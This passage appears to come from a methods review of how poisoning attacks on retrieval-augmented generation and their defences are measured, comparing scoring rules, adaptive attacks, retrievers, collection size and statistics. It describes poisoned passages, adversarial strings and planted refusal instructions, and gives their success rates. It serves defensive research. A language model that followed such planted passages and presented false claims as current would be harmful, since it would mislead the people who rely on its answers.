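Dahal and Xiong reviewed the 40 changed TrustRAG cases by hand. They confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented attacks but only 6 of the 20 introduced ones. In the other 14 cases counted as introduced attacks, TrustRAG's answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence. TrustRAG therefore prevented ten more attacks than it introduced, although the original counts were equal.

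GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response endorsed the target. Endorsements fell from 35 per 100 responses without a defence to 11 with TrustRAG, whereas string matching had found 60 in both cases. The judge was uncertain about 9 undefended and 10 defended answers. Even if all 10 uncertain defended answers were endorsements and none of the 9 undefended ones were, TrustRAG would have lowered the number from 35 to 21.

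On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, the scoring rule changed which defence came first:

| Defence | Contains the target | Endorses the target | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 | 13 |
| Cautious instruction | 70 | 55 | 13 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 | 11 |

KeywordAgg is best by string matching and TrustRAG is best by endorsement. The endorsement ranking does not depend on the uncertain cases. If TrustRAG had endorsed the target in all 11 of its uncertain answers, its total would be 18, still below KeywordAgg's 20.

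Longer answers have more chances to mention the target in passing, and TrustRAG's answers had a median length of about 170 words on a separate set of clean queries. An early error in the experiment shows how sensitive string matching is to length. The software had saved only the first line of each KeywordAgg response. On HotpotQA with five poisoned passages, string matching found the target in 26 of 100 first lines and in 91 of the full responses.

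#### How far to trust a judge

In a blind check of 95 answers, deliberately chosen to include many difficult cases, GPT-4o-mini gave a definite verdict on endorsement for 69, and a human reader agreed with 64 of those. Agreement was higher in *Cordon-MAS* (2026), where a judge matched the majority of three human readers on 98 of 100 answers. In the other two, the judge treated a hedged mention as an endorsement, so the resulting attack rates may be slightly too high.

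Using a language model as a judge does not by itself solve the problem of mentions. The judge in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) recognises paraphrases of an answer, which string matching fails to do, but it still counts any response that includes the attacker's answer as a success. Zhang and colleagues handle paraphrases by searching for a list of alternative wordings.

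Some responses present both the correct answer and the attacker's answer as plausible. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) labels these separately from "correct", "incorrect" and "neither". Counting them as successful attacks can double the attack success rate. In one test on MS MARCO, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered using MADAM-RAG, a defence in which several model instances debate the retrieved documents. Only the attacker's answer was supported in 25% of responses, and both answers were plausible in another 28%. The attack success rate was therefore 25% without the responses that presented both answers and 53% with them. Accuracy was 72% when those responses also counted as correct. The 53% and 72% add up to more than 100% because both figures include them.

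#### When the correct answer is present but overruled

The stricter string rule in He's thesis counts an attack as successful only if the correct value is absent from the answer. This avoids counting rejected claims as successes, but it can miss attacks that work. In three test cases, He inserted a fabricated 2026 amendment to the building rules and asked about each one six times. All 18 answers repeated the false value and described it as current. A typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm as the 2019 rule and then said an amendment had changed it to 900 mm.

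The strict rule counted none of these 18 answers as successful attacks, and the scoring marked 10 of them as fully correct. A builder who followed the answers would have used the false value. Judging whether each answer endorsed that value would probably have caught these cases, if the judge knew which rule was in force.

### Low attack success through refusal

Fewer endorsements do not necessarily mean more useful answers. GPT-4o-mini's correctness judgments were inconclusive for 147 of TrustRAG's answers to 200 clean HotpotQA queries, so Dahal and Xiong do not settle how much TrustRAG reduces utility. Refusals are easier to score, and He's thesis measured the effect of a defence that refuses often.

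The thesis tested LightRAG, which searches text passages and also a graph of entities and relations extracted from the documents. One defence, a source filter, pushes down passages from documents that are not on an approved list. Another checks each sentence of the answer against its cited sources and withholds the answer if it cannot confirm them. A third looks for contradictions in the graph and had no measurable effect. He asked 72 questions targeted by an attack on the graph and 78 untargeted ones, three times each:

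| Defence | Attack success | Refused | Correct, with refusals as wrong | Accuracy on untargeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Source filter and citation check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

Answers cited on average 96.9% of the passages injected for the question when there was no defence, and none with the source filter. The filter alone stopped most attacks and doubled the share of correct answers. Adding the citation check removed the last 5 successful attacks among 216 answers, but also removed 143 correct answers. With all three defences, attack success was also zero, but the system withheld its answer on 76% of all queries, including 73% of the untargeted ones.

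Measuring accuracy only on answered questions hides the damage done by refusals. The combination of source filter and citation check was correct on 84.0% of the targeted questions it answered, almost the same as the source filter alone. Attack rates should be reported with refusal rates, and accuracy should count refusals as wrong when the systems being compared refuse different numbers of questions.

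LightRAG cites whole files, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated passages. Every refusal in the main test followed a failure to confirm the answer rather than a detected contradiction. More precise citations would probably reduce refusals, so these results don't show that citation checking is a bad idea in general.

The source filter's good result is also limited because every genuine document in the test was on the approved list, so the list could not lower accuracy there. A variant of the filter that used a different part of the graph to spot outliers lowered clean accuracy by 32 points.

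In all 5 of the filter's remaining failures, the answer cited no injected passage, so a retrieval measure based on text passages would count those queries as unexposed. They were not ordinary mistakes, because the attacker's value never replaced the correct one in 450 answers from the clean collection. He later captured the full prompts for two similar cases and found the false claim in the graph's descriptions of entities and relations, which none of the defences checked. For a system like this, *E* has to include every route into the prompt, or successful attacks will be counted in *B*.

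Useful evidence also reached the answer by this route. He added a genuine amendment to the collection but left it off the approved list, so the filter kept its passages out of the prompt. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on the amendment, compared with 3 of 20 when the collection did not contain it. Recall@*k* calculated on text passages would have been zero for that document.

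## Attack strength, sample size and test corpus

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless the same attack often succeeds without the defence. The undefended success rate depends on the attack, the retriever and the collection.

### How strong the attack was

Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested seven defences against Phantom, one of the trigger-based attacks. Its success rate on Natural Questions was 0% without a defence, so no defence could lower it. The rate rose to 30% with query rewording before the search and to 14% with RobustRAG. The scoring counts every refusal as a success, and the undefended search had returned none of Phantom's documents, so the defences themselves probably caused most of the refusals counted as successes. When the team ranked documents by dot product instead of cosine, Phantom's success rate was 97%.

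PoisonedRAG's success also depends on which language model writes its false passages. The attack succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions queries with GPT-4o-mini and 84% with GPT-4.1. The team used GPT-4o-mini for the main benchmark because the attack then cost about $10 per dataset instead of $96.

Some attacks also vary a lot from run to run. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas ran a faster version of HotFlip with five random seeds against Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. A single string reached the top 20 for 45% of Natural Questions queries on average, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between runs, so one run with one string could easily give a baseline of 25% or 65%. With 50 strings, the average was 95% and the standard deviation 2 points. More rounds of token swaps generally made the attack stronger, as in the longer test of RAGPart and RAGMask.

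### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack is one designed to get past a known defence. Most published attack success rates instead come from attacks that researchers developed on undefended systems and then reused unchanged against the defence, although a real attacker who fails has good reason to try something else.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tests two defences against an attack that plants one fluent false passage per question. The attack's hit rate is the share of questions for which that passage reaches the top ten results. One defence is a reranker, a second model that reads the query and each passage together and reorders the results. The other adds hybrid search, which combines keyword and vector scores.

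| Defence | Hit rate, original attack | Hit rate, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | |
| Reranker | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 67.3% | 71.6% |

Adapting the attack cancelled more than half of the reranker's protection and a quarter of the combination's. It also slowed the attack from 15 minutes per document to between 42 and 51. Qian ran the adaptive attack only against the smallest of three rerankers. The two larger ones cut the original attack's hit rate to 68–69%, but their effect on the adaptive attack is unknown.

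Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested hybrid search against an attack that needs two planted documents to appear in the same results. To succeed overall, the attack must also keep the documents out of the results for most harmless queries, so that nobody notices them.

| Attack | Search | Documents in collection | Both retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vector only | 67,941 | 19 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
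| Original | Hybrid | 67,941 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Adaptive | Hybrid | 2,000 | 25 of 25 | 5 to 11 of 25 |

The paper concludes that hybrid search still makes attacks harder, comparing 38% for the original attack on vector search with 20–44% for the adaptive attack on hybrid search. But the 38% is the rate at which both documents were retrieved, and the 20–44% is overall success. On either measure, the adaptive attack did better against hybrid search than the original attack did against vector search. The much smaller collection may explain some of that difference. Thornton did not run the adaptive attack on vector search, so the results can't show how much hybrid search helps against it, if at all.

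Thornton had first tried a simpler adaptation, adding keywords to the documents, and it failed in all 25 configurations. If testing had stopped there, hybrid search would have looked safe from adaptive attackers. The strength of the evidence from a failed adaptive attack therefore depends on how much effort went into the attack.

The paper recommends giving keyword scores at least half the weight. At the two settings that do so, the adaptive attack succeeded in 9 and 11 of 25 trials, compared with 5 of 25 at the setting with less weight on keywords. The difference could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to prefer the recommended settings, since the original attack failed at all three.

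### Results depend on the retriever

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked eight retrievers with 10 or 50 meaningless strings. They optimised the strings separately for each retriever, using that retriever's own parameters. Contriever (the fine-tuned version) and BGE-M3 are smaller encoders, and the other six are built on large language models. The nDCG@10 scores were measured on clean collections and use a scale from 0 to 100.

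| Retriever | Natural Questions, nDCG@10 | ASR@20 with 10 / 50 strings | HotpotQA, nDCG@10 | ASR@20 with 10 / 50 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 49.8 | 78.8% / 94.8% | 63.8 | 94.4% / 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 60.6 | 6.3% / 21.2% | 69.5 | 22.7% / 55.0% |
| Qwen3 | 64.9 | 1.3% / 5.2% | 76.8 | 0.8% / 11.0% |
| Linq | 70.4 | 4.5% / 14.8% | 76.4 | 15.6% / 43.8% |
| GTE | 66.8 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 73.0 | 0.0% / 0.0% |
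| ReasonIR | 52.6 | 0.8% / 3.8% | 62.8 | 0.1% / 0.7% |
| DIVER | 54.2 | 10.6% / 20.7% | 65.8 | 3.7% / 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 60.7 | 5.4% / 11.9% | 44.4 | 8.7% / 24.1% |

On MS MARCO, 50 strings exposed 89.3% of queries with Contriever and at most 10.1% with any other retriever tested. Much of the poisoning literature uses Contriever, so the attack rates it reports, and the large reductions from defences, may not carry over to a system with a newer retriever.

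Retrievers that are better at finding relevant passages aren't reliably more resistant to attack. Linq had the highest nDCG@10 on Natural Questions and nearly the highest on HotpotQA, yet 50 strings exposed 44% of HotpotQA queries. ReasonIR was 14 points worse at finding relevant passages on HotpotQA but almost immune. Across the eight retrievers, the rank correlation between nDCG@10 and resistance to 50 strings is 0.45 on Natural Questions, 0.40 on MS MARCO and 0.14 on HotpotQA. With so few retrievers, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

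Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues likewise conclude that neither size nor architecture reliably predicts robustness. Size did seem to help within the Qwen3 family, where exposure on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11.0% for the largest, although the middle model did slightly better than the largest on Natural Questions.

GTE's attack success rates of zero are the most striking result and the easiest to overinterpret. The researchers' worst case, an attacker with full access to the retriever, is the worst only for this kind of attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested GTE Large, a smaller related model, and found that HotFlip succeeded 10% of the time and another attack 70%.

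The kind of attack also determines whether poisoned text made for one retriever works on another. When Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues moved their meaningless strings between retrievers, the success rate stayed below 1% for every pair. Qian's passages, tuned for Contriever, reached the top ten for 57–73% of questions with five other retrievers, two of them commercial. Those passages are readable text about the question, which any good retriever should rank highly. Keeping the choice of retriever secret therefore protects an operator from the strings but not from passages like Qian's.

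### Results depend on the collection

Zhang, Xin and colleagues also varied the collection. For each target question, they added 5 or 30 texts supporting the correct answer. The table gives the answer-level attack success rate on Natural Questions, followed by an F1 score for retrieving the poison, which combines the share of injected texts retrieved with the share of the top five they fill:

| Attack | Original collection | 5 texts added | 30 texts added |
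|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% / 0.96 | 11% / 0.48 | 3% / 0.19 |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 88% / 0.95 | 50% / 0.40 | 20% / 0.17 |
| Planted instruction to refuse | 85% / 0.75 | 3% / 0.06 | 2% / 0.02 |

The correct texts displaced some of the poisoned texts from the retrieved results and contradicted those that remained. CorruptRAG withstood this best, probably because its designers made each poisoned text effective on its own. After the first expansion, the retriever returned slightly less of CorruptRAG's poisoned text than of PoisonedRAG's, but CorruptRAG misled the model more than four times as often.

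The benchmark paper suggests enriching a collection as a simple defence, but the texts added in its test were unusually strong competition for the poisoned ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote them to support the known correct answer, and each began with the target question, much as PoisonedRAG's poisoned texts do. An operator who already knew the questions and answers would have little need for a search system, and ordinary new documents would rarely match a question so closely.

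Recall is hard to interpret on these collections. If the 30 added texts count as gold, a question with one original gold passage now has 31, and Recall@5 can't exceed about 0.16. If they don't count, they push the original passage out of the top five and recall falls towards zero. Yet the system's accuracy without an attack rose from 82% to 98%.

The expansion that weakened the attacks also increased the accuracy loss from one defence, TrustRAG. With no attack, TrustRAG's accuracy was often more than 20% below that of an undefended system, and the gap was clearest on the expanded collections. In the team's logs, its first filter often discarded all the retrieved texts, even when every one was harmless. TrustRAG looks for clusters of similar passages, and texts that all begin with the same question probably look like a cluster.

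#### Corpus size and poisoning ratio

Qian tested SilentRetrieval on collections of different sizes, always with 3,452 poisoned passages, one per question:

| Passages in collection | Share poisoned | Hit rate, top ten | Answers endorsing the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

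Making the collection 210 times as large lowered the hit rate by only 12 points. The results for the two largest collections come from a sample of 1,500 questions and have a margin of error of about 2 points.

Because the number of poisoned passages is fixed, collection size and poisoning ratio change together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. For an attack on chosen questions, the ratio is probably the less useful of the two. Each poisoned passage competes with the genuine passages that match its target question, and the poisoned passages for the other 3,451 questions hardly affect it. A ratio of 0.016% makes the attack look small, although the attacker had a passage for every test question.

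#### Two collections, two readings

Thornton compared a collection of questions and answers about computer security with one of Wikipedia articles, running nine attacks on each and checking the top ten results. Both planted documents came up in 4 of 9 attacks on the security collection and in all 9 on Wikipedia. Overall, 1 of 9 attacks succeeded on the security collection. None succeeded on Wikipedia, because the documents also came up for 50–70% of harmless queries and so failed the test of staying hidden.

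Thornton concludes that the Wikipedia collection is itself the defence. That holds if somebody notices the malicious documents and removes them. By the standard retrieval rate, however, Wikipedia did worse than the other collection, with malicious documents retrieved for every attacked query and for many harmless ones.

### Sampled collections and hand-placed poison

Searching millions of passages for every setting of an experiment is expensive, so researchers often keep the gold and poisoned documents and sample the rest. This removes most of the competition. Suppose that 100 genuine passages outrank a certain document in the full collection, so it has no chance of reaching the top five:

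| Share of other passages kept | Average number still ranked above it | Chance of reaching the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0% |
| 10% | 10 | 2% |
| 1% | 1 | Over 99% |

The same calculation applies to poisoned and gold documents, so sampling inflates both attack success and recall. Sampling can also hide the recall lost to a defence. If a defence lowers a gold passage's score, the passage may drop out of the top five in the full collection but remain in the top five in a sample, where fewer passages can outrank it.

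Thornton's follow-up test on Wikipedia may show this effect. In a sample of 2,000 articles, the planted documents came up for 92–100% of harmless queries, compared with 50–70% in the full collection of 96,561. The sample contained hardly any other text about computer security, so there was little else to retrieve for queries on the subject.

How researchers choose the sample matters as much as its size. Qian's 361,000-passage collection includes difficult passages chosen because they resemble correct ones, and every larger collection contains all of these difficult passages. Adding random Wikipedia passages creates little extra competition, which may be one reason the hit rate fell so slowly.

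Other experiments, including the main one in the CoordGuard study, skip the search and insert the poison directly into the candidate list that the defence filters. This assumes that the attack has already met the retrieval condition, at least as far as reaching the candidate list. Suppose a real search would bring poison into the candidates for 60% of queries, the poison would then always reach the top five without a defence, and the defence lets it through in a tenth of those cases. The true attack success rate falls from 60% to 6%, but direct insertion shows a fall from 100% to 10%. The measured benefit is 90 percentage points instead of 54, while the loss of recall on clean queries stays the same, so the trade-off between robustness and recall looks better than it is.

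Direct insertion can also distort recall under attack. If the experimenter adds poisoned documents to a full list of 50 candidates without removing any, every gold document in the list stays there, whereas a real search would drop some to make room. If the list always contains the gold document, the test leaves out every query for which the search would have missed it.

### What zero successes can rule out

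If an attack has a true success rate *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with zero successes at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a success | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 190 | 1.6% |

When no failures occur in *n* trials, and *n* is more than about 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/*n*. RAGuard's perfect score on 69 queries is therefore consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. Thornton reports that documents optimised for other collections were never retrieved when tested in a collection of a security company's manuals, but the paper made only three attempts and rightly presents them as illustrative.

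Rates based on only a few successes are nearly as imprecise. Thornton's 3 successes in 50 give a rate of 6%, with a 95% interval of 2.1–16.2%, whose upper bound is almost eight times the lower.

Even these intervals are too narrow when the trials aren't independent. Thornton's nine attacks on the security collection consisted of three scenarios, each repeated three times. The retriever returned both documents in none of the three attempts for one scenario, all three for another and one for the last. Repeating a scenario mostly gave the same result, so the test is closer to a sample of three than of nine.

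Intervals calculated over queries also leave out random variation in the attack. Qian gives the hit rate of 84.6% an interval of 83.2–86.0%, calculated by repeatedly resampling the 3,452 questions. This interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for how much the rate would change if Qian generated the poison again, and that variation was far larger for the single HotFlip strings.

### Paired tests on the same queries

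Most experiments run the same queries with and without the defence, which allows a paired test. This test excludes queries whose outcome did not change and compares the number of changes in each direction.

Across 50 attacks in Thornton's experiment, hybrid search prevented the retrieval of both documents in 19 and caused it in none. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split this lopsided would occur about 4 times in a million. Hybrid search also prevented overall success in 3 attacks and caused it in none, but under the same assumption, a split that lopsided would occur 25% of the time. These results are strong evidence that hybrid search blocks the retrieval of both documents in this attack, but very weak evidence that it lowers overall success.

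Pairing helps even more with recall, where the differences are usually smaller. Take 200 clean queries with one gold document each, and two defences that both lower Recall@*k* from 0.70 to 0.66:

| Defence | Queries that lost the gold document | Queries that gained it | Change in recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | −4 points | −7 to −1 |
| B | 44 | 36 | −4 points | −13 to +5 |

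Defence A almost certainly lowers recall. Analysing the two runs as if they used different queries would hide this, because the interval would then be about −13 to +5 for both defences.

#### Why "no significant loss" is not "no loss"

The test was too small to show whether defence B reduces recall. A paper could truthfully report no significant loss, because the confidence interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss of 12 points, which many operators would find unacceptable.

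To show that a loss is negligible, a researcher has to decide in advance how much would matter, say 2 points, and then check that the whole interval stays within that limit. With one gold document per query, the interval extends about

1.96 · √(*c* / *n*)

on either side of the measured change, where *c* is the share of queries whose outcome changed and *n* is the number of queries. If a defence changes the outcome for 10% of queries, that is 6 points with 100 queries, 2 points with 1,000 and 1 point with all 3,452 Natural Questions queries. Many poisoning experiments use 100 queries. That is plenty to detect a fall in attack success from 90% to 10%, but not to rule out a loss of 5 points of recall. Recall on a clean collection requires no poisoned documents, so researchers could measure it on the full query set even when they can afford to attack only 100 queries.

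Qian reports a similar result. Human readers flagged 14.7% of 150 SilentRetrieval passages as suspicious and 7.3% of 150 genuine ones, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* ≈ 0.064). Qian rightly does not conclude that readers can't tell the passages apart, and notes that a larger sample might reveal a difference.

### Checking a claimed gain against its cost

This is roughly the minimum a reader needs, with Thornton's test of hybrid search as an example:

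| Information needed | Thornton's test of hybrid search |
|---|---|
| Attack success without the defence | Both documents retrieved in 19 of 50 attacks, at least one in 36 |
| Attack success with the defence, by the same rule | Both in 0 of 50, with no figure for at least one |
| Recall@*k* on a clean collection, with and without the defence at that same setting | Not measured |
| Recall@*k* under attack, with and without the defence | Not measured |
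| Result of an adaptive attack | Both documents retrieved in 25 of 25 attempts |
| Retriever, *k* and collection | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, top five, 67,941 documents, but only 2,000 for the adaptive attack |
| How the poison got in | Added to the collection, not to the candidates |
| Number of trials, and changes in each direction | 50 attacks, of which the defence blocked 19 and introduced none |

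Hybrid search may well preserve recall, since many operators adopt it to improve their results. However, Thornton estimated the trade-off from other studies and did not measure it on these documents.
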